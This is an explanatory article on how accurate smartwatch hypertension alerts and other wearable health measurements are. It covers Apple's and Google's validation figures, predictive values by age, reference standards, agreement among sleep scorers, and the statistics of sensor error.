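Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues did this calculation for the United States in a research letter that JAMA published on 9 February 2026. They took the prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension from a national health survey and limited the analysis to people who could use the feature: adults aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and were unaware of having high blood pressure. For this whole population, HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* reports a positive predictive value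 of 69.1% and a negative predictive value of 79.0%. Together with the likelihood ratios, these values imply that just under 30% of eligible adults have hypertension without knowing it.

Individual groups differ much more, as the figures in University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* show:

| Group | Chance of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
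| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

In the under-30 row, the starting probability of 14% is odds of 0.163. An alert multiplies the odds by 5.35, giving 0.87, which is a probability of 0.87 / 1.87, or 47%. For people aged 60 and over, the starting probability of 45% is odds of 0.82. An alert raises the odds to 4.4, a probability of 81%, and the absence of an alert lowers them to 0.52, a probability of 34%.

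Among 1,000 wearers aged 60 or over, 450 have hypertension. The watch alerts 185 of them and 42 of the 550 who don't have it, so 185 of the 227 alerts are correct. The remaining 773 wearers get no alert, but 265 of them have hypertension. Among 1,000 wearers under 30, the watch alerts 58 of the 140 who have hypertension and 66 of the 860 who don't, so slightly more than half of the alerts are false.

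An alert is worth acting on at any age, because even a young adult who gets one has a 47% chance of having hypertension, which a cuff can confirm cheaply. What the absence of an alert means depends far more on who the wearer is. A 65-year-old who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having hypertension, which is higher than the chance for an average eligible adult who doesn't own a watch. Cohen told MedTech Dive that the absence of an alert gives only limited reassurance, particularly to older people and others at higher risk.

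These percentages are less exact than they look. The confidence intervals AAFP gives for an alert run from 39% to 56% in people under 30 and from 76% to 86% in people 60 and over. Cohen and colleagues also applied the same two likelihood ratios to every group, but Apple's results differ by age. After adjustment for other characteristics, sensitivity in participants under 60 was 0.69 times that in older participants, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. Apple published only these ratios, but if specificity were 86% in the older group, it would be about 94% in the younger group. The false alarm rate would then be more than twice as high in older people (14% against 6%), but the rate of correct alerts only about one and a half times as high. An alert at 60 or over would therefore be weaker evidence than the population average implies, so the true figure for that group is probably somewhat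 below 81%.

The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* reports that Cohen and colleagues acknowledged relying on Apple's accuracy estimates, which might not fully reflect how the feature performs. If sensitivity or specificity is lower among ordinary owners than among participants told to wear the watch 12 hours a day, every row of the table would change.

### How recruitment lifts the predictive value

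A company can raise a study's predictive value without changing its model, by recruiting more people who are likely to have the condition. Apple recruited some participants because they were likely to have hypertension, and 31.4% of those it analysed did. This is reasonable, because a study with few hypertensive participants would measure sensitivity poorly. But the 70.9% predictive value depends on the mix of participants Apple recruited.

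If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the chance that an alert is right depends on how common hypertension is in the group. With a likelihood ratio of 5.35, an alert would be right 37% of the time in a group where 10% have hypertension, and 84% of the time in a group where half do. In Apple's test set of 2,236 people held out from development, 64% had hypertension, so an alert would be right about 90% of the time.

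The choice of participants made little difference to the feature's overall predictive value, since the study's 70.9% is close to the 69.1% that Cohen and colleagues estimated for all eligible American adults. It matters much more for individual buyers, who may be younger and fitter than the participants. Folmsbee assumed that 20% of users have undiagnosed hypertension and got a predictive value of 56%.

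Viz HCM, the heart-muscle software that the FDA compared with Apple's, shows how strongly prevalence can affect predictive value. Its sensitivity of 68.4% and specificity of 99.1% are both far better than Apple's, and its positive likelihood ratio is about 76. Its positive predictive value is only 13.7%, because the FDA summary calculates it for a group in which two people in a thousand have the disease. A reader who compared only the predictive values, 70.9% for Apple's software and 13.7% for Viz HCM, would conclude that Apple's is the better detector.

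Apple's table shows that sensitivity and specificity are only roughly constant as prevalence changes, though textbooks often treat them as fixed. Recruiting people at risk also changes the mix of blood pressures among people with hypertension and among those without it. The specificity of 92.3% is an average of 95.3% among people with normal pressure and 82.8% among people with elevated pressure, who made up about a quarter of those without hypertension. If they had made up half, specificity would have been 89%. If only a quarter of the people with hypertension had been in stage 2, instead of nearly half, sensitivity would have been about 36%. Both changes together would lower the positive likelihood ratio from 5.35 to about 3.2. A buyer whose group has milder hypertension and more borderline pressure than Apple's participants can expect the alert to be less informative, even before allowing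 for prevalence.

### What happens when the test repeats every month

The watch repeats its test every 30 days, so an owner who keeps the feature on for years has many chances to get a false alert.

How fast false alerts accumulate depends on why they happen. If each period's result were independent of the others, a person without hypertension would have a 0.923⁶, or about 62%, chance of getting through six periods without a false alert, so about 38% of people without hypertension would get at least one. At the other extreme, if the same 7.7% of people got a false alert every period and everyone else never did, specificity over six periods would still be 92.3%.

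Apple tested whether false alerts recur in the same people over two years, using participants who had data for six separate 30-day periods. The FDA summary reports that 86.4% of the 187 participants without hypertension got no alert in any period. Among the 121 of them with normal blood pressure, 92.5% got no alert. In a single period, 95.3% of people with normal blood pressure got no alert, so if errors were independent, about 75% would have had none across all six. Both results are much closer to what would happen if false alerts always recurred in the same people than if they were independent.

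The comparison has a weakness, because the 62% is calculated from the main study's specificity and the 86.4% comes from a different, much smaller sample. Apple adjusted the results for demographic differences between the two samples, but this can miss other differences. If the long-term participants were simply less prone to false alerts, with a specificity of 97.6% in each period, independent errors would also give 86.4% after six periods. The 86.4% also has a wide confidence interval, from 80.2% to 92.5%.

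The timing of the alerts is better evidence because it doesn't require comparing samples. Most of the people without hypertension who ever got an alert got one in the first month, and the number of people getting a first alert tended to fall after that. If errors were independent, first-time false alerts would arrive at a nearly steady rate, with only about a fifth in the first month. Some wearers are evidently prone to false alerts from the start, and the rest mostly are not.

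One would expect this from a 30-day average, which leaves mainly the errors that stay the same for a given person. These errors might come, for example, from blood pressure just below the cut-off or from arteries that produce a pulse wave typical of hypertension. In the main study, older and heavier participants had more false alerts, and neither age nor weight changes much in a month.

False alarms tend to recur in the same people, so years of use will not bring a steady stream of new ones to everyone. It also means that a repeat alert adds little evidence. If someone gets an alert and then gets normal cuff readings for a week, a second alert a month later is probably the same error and should count for much less than the first.

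A similar problem arises when the watch gives no alerts, and it matters more for health. If misses were independent, the watch would catch about 96% of people with hypertension within six periods, because the chance of missing someone six times in a row would be 0.588⁶, or 4%. A 65-year-old with no alerts in six periods would then have only a 5% chance of hypertension. If the watch instead misses the same people every time, that chance stays at 34%. The real figure is somewhere in between, but the FDA summary gives no long-term sensitivity that would pin it down. Since false alerts mostly recur, misses probably do too, which would make a year without alerts little stronger evidence against hypertension than a month without one.

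Repeating the analysis every 30 days is still useful for people whose blood pressure rises while they own the watch, and Apple gives this as its reason for doing so.

### Where Apple set the threshold, and who objects

Developers plot the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows sensitivity and false-alarm rate at each threshold. Apple drew the curve from its development data and chose a high-specificity point on it before testing the feature in the main study. Apple has not published the curve, so outsiders can't tell how many more cases a lower threshold would have caught.

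In the interview *How Apple built hypertension notifications for Apple Watch* (2026), Steve Waydo, Apple's director for health sensing, said that Apple tries above all to make each notification trustworthy and accepts that it will miss some cases. He said that owners who get false alarms stop paying attention to alerts, including the correct ones. A more sensitive setting would also alert people who don't need it, which in his view "undermines the utility of the whole thing".

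Cohen thinks Apple has its priorities the wrong way round for hypertension. In Healthcare Brew's *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* (2026), she says that checking a false alarm for cancer can be expensive, while the worst result of a false hypertension alert is a blood pressure check, which people are supposed to have anyway. The same article cites a 2023 study in which careful measurement in a doctor's office identified 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension, compared with 41% for the watch. The figures come from different studies, so the gap is only approximate.

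By contrast, Folmsbee objects that the watch's accuracy hardly matters, whether its sensitivity is 20% or 80%, because everyone who gets an alert would compete for appointments in a primary care system that is already short of them. He imagines 10 million users, of whom 2 million have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 of them, miss 1,180,000 and falsely alert 640,000 people without the condition, leaving 1,460,000 people with alerts.

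Cohen's estimate of the cost seems more accurate. Apple asks people who get an alert to log cuff readings for seven days and discuss them at their next appointment, so they don't have to book a special visit. A week of normal readings also gives a doctor little to do. Folmsbee's worry applies more to people who don't own a cuff, since they would have to buy or borrow one. Adam Bress of the University of Utah, the senior author of the JAMA letter, advises clinicians to begin with a high-quality office measurement and then consider home or 24-hour readings to confirm the diagnosis.

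The two-year results also weaken Apple's case for such a strict threshold. About 14% of healthy owners had a false alarm within six periods, and most of the alerts came in the first month. If errors had been independent from one period to the next, the share would have been more than a third, and caution would have been essential. Apple could probably have accepted more false alarms without owners learning to ignore the watch. It is impossible to say how many more, because nobody has published what owners do after a false alert. Apple cannot see this either, because its privacy rules keep the results on people's own devices.

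An editorial on the JAMA analysis, co-written by researchers from Harvard's school of public health, made a different criticism, that doctors expect a screening test to be good at ruling out disease but this one misses 59% of cases. The Independent quotes the editorial's conclusion that the feature "is not suitable for large-scale, reliable hypertension screening".

Apple's validation paper, published in September 2025, describes its hypertension notification feature as "unlike a screening or diagnostic test" because it works passively in the background, on a device that people bought for other reasons. Apple does not offer the feature as a replacement for a blood pressure cuff. The intended use approved by the FDA includes the sentence "The absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension", and Apple reminds users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will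 get an alert.

The validation result is good as far as alerts are concerned, because many people with undiagnosed hypertension aren't having their blood pressure checked. For them, the alternative to the watch is often no test at all, so finding 41% of them is a gain. Euronews (2025) reported that Apple expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension. For every million such people it finds, the watch would miss about 1.4 million at the study's sensitivity and send about 450,000 false alerts at the predictive value for American adults.

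That answer is much weaker for people who get no alert. A wearer of 60 or over who gets none still has a 34% chance of hypertension, whether or not the feature is called a screening test. A disclaimer also doesn't control what wearers conclude. Cohen has met several patients who objected to a diagnosis of hypertension because their watch had not alerted them, though a few patients in one doctor's practice can't show how common this is or whether it delays treatment. Apple could easily reduce the risk by telling each user the chance of hypertension that remains at their age after a month without an alert, instead of the general warning on its support page that not all people with hypertension receive a notification. In the meantime, wearers who get no alert still need the usual checks, which American guidelines recommend every three to five years for adults under 40 without additional risk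 factors and every year for people over 40.

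## The clinical measurement a model is compared with

Apple's alerts have a sensitivity of 41.2% when compared with a home cuff. A model's error rates depend on the measurement that researchers treat as the truth, and that measurement has errors too.

### What makes a measurement a reference standard

A reference standard is the accepted clinical measurement that researchers compare with a model's output. A measurement usually gains acceptance when a professional body publishes rules for taking it, or when many laboratories take it in the same way. Acceptance is also more likely if an instrument captures the data, because observers tend to see what they expect, and if the raw recording is kept so that another expert can reread it.

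Researchers at the Digital Medicine Society and Case Western Reserve University used these properties to rank reference measures in seven categories, from best to worst, in *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* (2025).

| Category | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining reference measure | An objective recording on which the medical definition itself depends, with a published standard | Brain, eye and muscle recording for sleep stages |
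| Principal reference measure | An objective recording, usually without a standard of its own | Fingertip oximeter for blood oxygen |
| Manual reference measure | Something a trained health professional sees, hears or feels | Counting breaths by watching the chest |
| Reported reference measure | A report by the patient, or by someone such as a parent | Sleep diary for time in bed |
| Novel manual comparator | A new method of professional observation | Marking each bout of scratching on a video of the night |
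| Novel reported comparator | A new kind of report | A diary of daily activities, written for one study |
| Anchor measure | A related measure in different units | A doctor's tremor score from 0 to 4, for a sensor that measures acceleration |

If none of the four existing kinds of reference measure suits, researchers develop a novel comparator and write down the method before the study begins. An anchor measure is the last resort, because researchers can only check whether it rises and falls with the device's output. They need several anchors, since an algorithm tuned to match one anchor reproduces its faults. For example, a tremor sensor tuned to doctors' scores would be limited by what the doctors can see.

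According to the framework, researchers should pass over a higher category of reference only if it would put participants at unacceptable risk or doesn't suit them. Cost and convenience are rarely good enough reasons. For blood pressure, the defining reference is a catheter in an artery. Because that is invasive, researchers may instead use an automatic cuff, which is a principal reference. Automatic cuffs can be unsuitable for people with an irregular heart rhythm, for whom the best choice may be a trained person using a hand-operated cuff.

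The right reference depends on what a watch is claimed to do. An arterial catheter is the best reference for a watch claimed to show the wearer's current blood pressure, but it would be a poor one for a watch claimed to detect hypertension, because doctors diagnose hypertension from cuff readings, using thresholds set for those readings.

### The accepted reference for each condition

| What the wearable claims to detect or measure | Accepted reference | Why a simpler measurement falls short |
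|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Automatic cuff over 24 hours, or home cuff readings averaged over days or weeks | One reading at a clinic covers one moment, and some people are nervous there |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG), or an ECG patch worn for days, with a clinician reading the trace | A standard 12-lead recording lasts ten seconds, and the rhythm may come and go |
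| Sleep stages | Overnight recording of brain, eyes and muscles (polysomnography) | Pulse and stillness are only indirect signs of a sleep stage |
| Blood oxygen | Arterial blood sample, analysed by a laboratory device called a CO-oximeter | A fingertip oximeter can't tell working haemoglobin from haemoglobin that is unable to carry oxygen |
| Walking | Trained observers who watch or film the walker and mark each step, or a laboratory system of motion-tracking cameras | Patients can't report their own stride length |

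The two accepted references for hypertension, ambulatory and home monitoring, both use a cuff but identify slightly different groups of people. Ambulatory monitoring takes readings over 24 hours, including during sleep, when blood pressure normally falls. The 2017 American guidelines therefore treat a 24-hour average of 125/75 mmHg as equivalent to 130/80 mmHg at home. A home cuff can cover weeks instead of one day, but it only takes readings when the person sits down to use it. Someone whose pressure is high mainly at night or at work can have hypertension by the 24-hour monitor and normal pressure by the home cuff.

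The timing of the clinical measurement matters most for heart rhythm. If a watch detects signs of atrial fibrillation on Monday and a clinic records a normal ECG on Friday, the watch's result may still have been correct. Researchers avoid this problem by having participants wear an ECG patch and the watch at the same time.

To get reference values for blood oxygen, researchers draw arterial blood from volunteers while they breathe air with less oxygen than usual. The air is low in oxygen because a study of healthy people at rest would contain hardly any low values.

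Some of the best references work only in a laboratory, but the product is meant for the home. The 2025 framework recommends starting in the laboratory with the best reference, then deciding what could go wrong at home. If people might strap the device on badly, a usability test can be enough. If heat or stray light might affect the sensor, it needs more bench verification. A second analytical study at home is necessary only if the surroundings change how the signal relates to the result. This is likely with walking, because a patient who strides down a straight corridor may shuffle and turn among furniture at home. Researchers can then accept a lower-ranked reference at home, such as video, to supplement the laboratory result.

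### How often sleep experts agree

Polysomnography is the reference standard for measuring sleep, but much of it depends on human judgement. A technician attaches electrodes to the head and face, and a trained scorer later divides the night's recording into 30-second epochs. The scorer labels each epoch as wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, which are N1 (the lightest), N2, and N3 (often called deep sleep).

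Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, gave the same 50 recordings to ten experienced scorers from seven sleep centres. Two scorers picked at random agreed on 79.1% of epochs, while all ten agreed on 48%.

Sleep researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which removes the agreement that would happen by chance:

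kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nikkonen and colleagues found an overall kappa of 0.71 and observed agreement of 79.1%, which implies that two scorers would have agreed on about 27% of epochs by chance. Chance agreement is this high because N2 alone fills over 40% of the night. Agreement was highest for REM sleep (0.86) and lowest for N1 (0.41).

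These disagreements add up to large differences in nightly totals, which are what a watch shows its owner. Averaged over the 50 recordings, one scorer found 127 minutes of deep sleep a night and another found 53. Across all the scorers, average total sleep differed by up to 37 minutes a night. A watch that showed 90 minutes of deep sleep would be well below the first scorer's average and well above the second's.

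Disagreement among scorers therefore limits how high any model can score. On average, a scorer matched the majority of the ten on 86.3% of epochs. This figure is slightly too high because each scorer's own vote counted towards the majority. If the majority is taken as the truth, a model that reproduced it perfectly would score only about 86% against a single scorer, and a model as good as a typical scorer would score about 79%. A model that scores 95% against a single scorer has probably learned that scorer's habits and would score lower at another hospital.

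Automatic scoring of laboratory recordings is already close to this limit. In *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights*, the sleep-staging program *YASA* matched human scoring on 82.9% of 430,813 epochs from healthy young adults. Testing against a consensus of several experts can raise the limit, because it removes some of their individual habits. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, four human scorers matched a consensus on 90.2% to 91.6% of epochs, and the model matched it on 90.7%. N1 is still hard to score. *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* reports 85.6% agreement with a consensus of three experts overall, but 57.9% for N1.

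Human scorers agree with each other even less when patients are ill, which further limits the agreement a model can be expected to reach. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* compared a model with two human scorers on 31 recordings. The model's kappa was 0.59 with one scorer and 0.58 with the other, while the scorers' kappa with each other was 0.54. The researchers had picked 21 of the recordings because the model and the original scorer disagreed about them, so typical recordings would give higher figures. But a developer who saw only the 0.59 might have tried to fix a model that agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other.

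The ceiling varies. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports a kappa of 0.93 among three scorers. Leger, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Polysomnography in Transition*, describe a course of eight online lectures in Taiwan that raised agreement among 70 scorers from 74.6% to 82.3%. High agreement can also come from shared habits, including shared mistakes. In the study by Nikkonen and colleagues, both scorers in each of the three pairs that agreed most worked at the same centre.

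Scorers also disagree about sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, compared ten scorers second by second and found a kappa of at most 0.32 for the breathing events they marked. Comparing second by second is a strict test, because scorers who agree that an event happened may still disagree about when it began.

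Even a perfectly scored polysomnogram may not represent a person's usual sleep. People tend to sleep worse on their first night wearing electrodes, and Leger and colleagues note that US and European regulators therefore recommend two consecutive nights in trials of insomnia drugs. A watch that has recorded a month of ordinary sleep could be closer to the wearer's usual pattern than a single-night polysomnogram, and a study that treated the polysomnogram as the truth would count the difference as the watch's error.

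### What an imperfect reference does to a model's figures

Errors in the reference change a model's apparent sensitivity and specificity by an amount that can be calculated. Let p be the true prevalence, Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference.

The people whom the reference labels as having the condition are a mixture. A share p × Seᵣ of the whole group really has it, and a share (1 − p) × (1 − Spᵣ) does not. The model flags a proportion Se of those who have the condition and a proportion 1 − Sp of those who don't. Its apparent sensitivity is the flagged part divided by the whole mixture:

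apparent sensitivity = [p × Seᵣ × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Spᵣ) × (1 − Sp)] / [p × Seᵣ + (1 − p) × (1 − Spᵣ)]

The same reasoning, applied to the people whom the reference labels as healthy, gives

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Spᵣ × Sp + p × (1 − Seᵣ) × (1 − Se)] / [(1 − p) × Spᵣ + p × (1 − Seᵣ)]

Both formulas assume that the model's errors are independent of the reference's. Among people who truly have the condition, the model must be equally likely to miss those the reference caught and those the reference missed. Among people without the condition, the model must be equally likely to give a false positive whether or not the reference did.

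Suppose researchers test a watch on 1,000 people, 400 of whom have hypertension, and compare its results with a single blood pressure check in a doctor's office. The check correctly identifies 55% of people with hypertension and 90% of people without it, which is close to what Google measured in the study below. The watch is more accurate, with a true sensitivity of 66% and a true specificity of 90%.

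| | Office check says hypertension | Office check says no hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| People who have hypertension | 220 | 180 |
| People who don't | 60 | 540 |
| Total | 280 | 720 |
| Watch alerts | 145 + 6 = 151 | 119 + 54 = 173 |

Compared with the office check, the watch appears to detect 151 of 280 people, a sensitivity of 54%, and to correctly clear 547 of 720, a specificity of 76%. Its true sensitivity is 66% and its true specificity is 90%. Most of the 173 apparent false alarms are correct alerts about people whom the office check missed.

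A perfect watch would also do badly in this study. It would alert exactly the 400 people with hypertension, but only 220 of them are among the 280 people the office check labelled hypertensive, so its apparent sensitivity would be 79%. Its apparent specificity would be 75%, because 540 of the 720 people the check labelled normal would get no alert. These figures are the check's positive and negative predictive values, so they change with prevalence. If only 100 of the 1,000 participants had hypertension, the check would correctly label 55 people hypertensive and wrongly label 90, and the perfect watch would have an apparent sensitivity of 38%. For a rare condition, even a small rate of false positives in the reference can make a good model look useless.

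The comparison instead makes a model look better than it is when the model and the reference make the same mistakes. At the extreme, a watch that repeated every error of the office check would appear to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, when its true figures were 55% and 90%. This can happen when the labels for training and testing come from the same flawed source. Oura, which makes a sensor ring, puts the share of people with white coat hypertension at 15% to 30%. A model trained on office readings could learn to flag these people, and a test against office readings would count those flags as correct. An irregular heartbeat may also cause shared errors, since it can make an automatic cuff inaccurate and changes the pulse wave that a watch records.

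If researchers know the reference measurement's error rates, they can calculate a model's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. They can learn those rates only by comparing the reference with a better measurement, which for hypertension is usually ambulatory blood pressure monitoring.

### Google's test against a 24-hour monitor

Google used 24-hour ambulatory monitoring as the reference for its hypertension model and compared the model with existing ways of screening. 赵 (2026), in *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, explains that earlier evaluations of such models had done neither. Two Google scientists, Paolo Di Achille and Ming-Zher Poh, announced the results on 5 November 2026 in Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*, and the full study appeared in Nature.

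The system, AI-PPG-ACC-HTN, uses the watch's PPG sensor and accelerometer. 虎嗅's *谷歌在《自然》发表AI智能手表血压异常检测研究，不依赖袖带但未给出血压值* (2026) explains that the accelerometer picks up the body's tiny recoil at each heartbeat. As in Apple's two-stage method, the first stage of training used unlabelled recordings, in this case more than 490,000 hours from 2,109 people. The software summarises 15-second pieces of signal, averages the summaries over several days and adds the wearer's height as a proxy for artery length. A simple model turns the result into a probability of hypertension.

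Google recruited 196 people for the test at five US clinical centres, none of whom had a history of cardiovascular disease or took blood pressure medication, according to IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026). Each participant had a result from the watch, an office cuff check and 24-hour monitoring. The test used the 24-hour monitoring as the reference for judging both the watch and the office check.

| | Watch | Office cuff |
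|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (reported) | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Specificity (reported) | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value (reported) | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| People with hypertension flagged (derived) | 50 of 76 | 42 of 76 |
| People without hypertension flagged (derived) | 12 of 120 | 12 of 120 |

The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the reported percentages. If 76 of the 196 participants had hypertension, detecting 50 and 42 of them gives exactly the reported sensitivities. With 12 false positives in each row among the other 120 participants, the counts also match the reported specificity and both predictive values.

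The watch therefore found eight more people than the cuff did, a difference that 赵 reports was not statistically significant. Both methods examined the same 76 people, so only those on whom they disagreed can show which is better. If the two methods missed people independently of each other, the watch alone would have found about 22 people and the cuff alone about 14. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. An eight-person lead would have been significant only if the watch and the cuff had disagreed on 12 or fewer people.

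On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about 5 percentage points higher for the cuff to 26 points higher for the watch. A study with a good chance of confirming a true difference of this size would need roughly 330 people with hypertension, more than four times as many as this study had.

DeGeurin (2026), in *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better*, quotes the team as saying the system has "accuracy levels comparable to traditional cuffed blood pressure devices". The data don't establish that the two are equal, because the watch's true sensitivity could be as much as 26 points above the cuff's or about 5 points below it. The cuff reading in that comparison was a single office check, which missed 34 of the 76 people with hypertension. A watch that matches this check is useful for screening, but it doesn't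 match a cuff used properly over several days.

Google also tested the watch as a second check on people whose first screening result was high. IT之家 reports a sensitivity of 78.4%, a specificity of 90.9% and a positive predictive value of 96.7%. These figures fit 29 correct alerts among 37 people with hypertension and one false alarm among 11 without it, though the counts are again derived. With only 11 people in the latter group, one more false alarm would have lowered the specificity by nine percentage points. The predictive value is high largely because about three-quarters of those tested had hypertension. 虎嗅 notes that repeated home cuff readings found more cases than the watch at this stage but also gave more false alarms.

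IT之家 writes that Google's study underlies Blood Pressure Trends, but the product manager Thng named a different model, WavesFM, which was trained on data from far more people. The study's 65.8% may therefore not apply to the Pixel Watch's monthly summary.

### Why nobody can rank Google's result against Apple's

Part of the gap between Google's sensitivity of 65.8% and Apple's 41.2% may be real, but the two companies used different references. Someone whose blood pressure is high only at night could count as a missed case in Google's study and as a healthy person correctly left unflagged in Apple's. Errors in either reference would also lower the reported figures, but neither company's published results show by how much.

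The participants also differed. Google excluded people who took blood pressure medication, which would still admit someone with known but untreated hypertension, whereas Apple excluded anyone with a diagnosis. Apple's feature detects stage 2 hypertension far more often than stage 1, so its overall detection rate would have been higher in a study with more severe cases. Google also accepted slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 90% against Apple's 92.3%, and a lower threshold catches more cases.

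The office cuff detected 55% of the people who had hypertension in Google's study and 71% in the 2023 study of careful office measurement. Differences in technique and participants changed the result for an ordinary cuff by 16 points, well over half of the 25-point gap between the two watches.

Comparisons with other products are also unreliable. Oura reports a sensitivity of 62% for its ring, apparently measured against members' own reports that they have hypertension. There is also no settled protocol that would make the figures comparable. The FDA issued draft guidance on testing cuffless blood pressure devices in January 2026, and 虎嗅 reports that it has not been finalised. To find out which watch is better, researchers would have to test both on the same people against the same 24-hour monitor, with thresholds set to give the same specificity.

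## Limits of sensor precision

A watch's readings contain errors even when the reference standard is perfect. Some of the error is bias, which shifts readings in the same direction each time. The rest is imprecision, the scatter of repeated measurements around their average. Averaging many readings reduces the scatter but not the bias.

### When averaging helps

ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing blood pressure cuffs, allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. About two-thirds of errors usually lie within one standard deviation of the average.

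Suppose a watch measures systolic pressure with no bias and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and its wearer's true pressure is 125 mmHg. A reading crosses the 130 mmHg threshold only if it is more than 5 mmHg too high, which is 0.625 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 27% of the time.

The average of n independent readings has a smaller spread:

spread of the average = spread of one reading / √n

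With 16 readings the spread falls from 8 to 8/4 = 2 mmHg. The threshold is then 2.5 standard deviations away, and the average crosses it less than 1% of the time. Bias changes the outcome completely:

| Watch, for a wearer at 125 mmHg | One reading at or above 130 | Average of 16 at or above 130 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, spread of 8 | 27% | 0.6% |
| Reads 5 too high, spread of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads 7 too high, spread of 8 | 60% | 84% |

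If a patient's true blood pressure is 5 mmHg below the threshold, a watch that reads 5 mmHg too high will put half of its readings above the threshold, and averaging them will not change that proportion. If the watch reads 7 mmHg too high, averaging makes a wrong result more likely, because it reduces the random errors that sometimes bring a reading back below the threshold. ISO 81060-2 would accept a cuff with a bias of 5 mmHg but reject one with a bias of 7 mmHg.

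The formula also holds only if the errors in the readings are independent, which is doubtful for a watch, since Apple's false hypertension alerts tended to recur in the same people. Suppose half of the error variance (the square of the spread) comes from something constant about the wearer, such as stiff arteries. Averaging 16 readings then reduces the spread only to 5.8 mmHg, and the average for a typical wearer at 125 has about a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. Averaging thousands of readings would lower that chance only to about 19%.

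### Reliability, validity and three statistics

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if that result is correct. A watch that reads 130 every morning for someone whose true value is 125 is reliable but not valid. Reliability is easier to study because it requires only repeated measurements of the same people, whereas validity requires a reference standard. A good reliability result can easily be mistaken for proof of accuracy.

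Limits of agreement describe validity. Researchers take many simultaneous pairs of readings, subtract the reference from the watch each time, and calculate

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

About 95% of the differences between the watch and the reference device fall between the limits of agreement. The midpoint of the limits is the bias, and the distance between them reflects the imprecision. For an unbiased watch whose differences have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the limits are −15.7 and +15.7 mmHg, so a wearer with a blood pressure of 125 mmHg could see readings from about 109 to 141.

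The intraclass correlation (ICC) usually describes reliability, though researchers also use it to compare two devices. In its simplest form it is

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) runs from 0 to 1, and a common convention calls values above 0.9 excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 good and 0.5 to 0.75 moderate. The ICC depends on who is in the study as well as on the device. If participants' true blood pressures have a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, a watch whose errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg has an ICC of 256 / (256 + 64) = 0.80. Among people whose true pressures have a standard deviation of only 8 mmHg, the same watch has an ICC of 0.50.

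The smallest detectable change is the difference between two readings that chance error would rarely produce:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation between people's readings × √(1 − ICC)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The √2 accounts for error in both readings. For the watch with a spread of 8 mmHg, the standard error of measurement is 8 mmHg and the smallest detectable change is 22 mmHg. One blood pressure drug typically lowers systolic pressure by roughly 10 mmHg, so two single readings are not enough to tell whether it is working. Two averages, each of 16 independent readings, would be enough because they reduce the smallest detectable change to 5.5 mmHg. A constant bias cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, so a watch that reports only a trend can tolerate it.

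Donoso Brown, Miller Neilan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Psychometrics of Accelerometer Data for Independent Monitoring*, show how the ICC can mislead. They measured how long 25 healthy adults took to do ten repetitions of everyday tasks while wearing a Microsoft Band, a fitness wristband that is no longer sold. The ICC was 0.80 for tying a shoe and only 0.31 for writing a name, but people's times also differed far more for the shoe (a standard deviation of 18.4 seconds, against 7.1 for writing). The formula above gives a standard error of about 8 seconds for the shoe and 6 for writing, so the task with the poorer ICC had the smaller error in seconds.

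Some of that error also came from the participants, who Donoso Brown and colleagues suspect were getting used to writing the name "Taylor Swift" from one trial to the next. A repeat test on people always combines the device's inconsistency with their own.

### Where errors in the light signal come from

Each heartbeat causes only a small variation in the light returning to the sensor, most of which is steady. Anything that reduces this variation, or changes the light by more than the heartbeat does, makes the measurement worse.

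Motion is the largest source of error in wrist heart-rate readings. When the arm swings, blood and tissue shift under the sensor, and the gap between sensor and skin opens and closes. A runner taking 170 steps a minute disturbs the signal 2.8 times a second, while a heart beating 150 times a minute produces a pulse 2.5 times a second. A filter that keeps frequencies between 0.5 and 15 cycles a second keeps both. If the software then follows the steps instead of the pulse, the watch shows 170 beats a minute. This error, called cadence lock, is a bias of 20 beats a minute that averaging over the run will not remove. Software can use the accelerometer's record of the steps to subtract their rhythm from the signal, but this becomes very hard when the two rhythms coincide.

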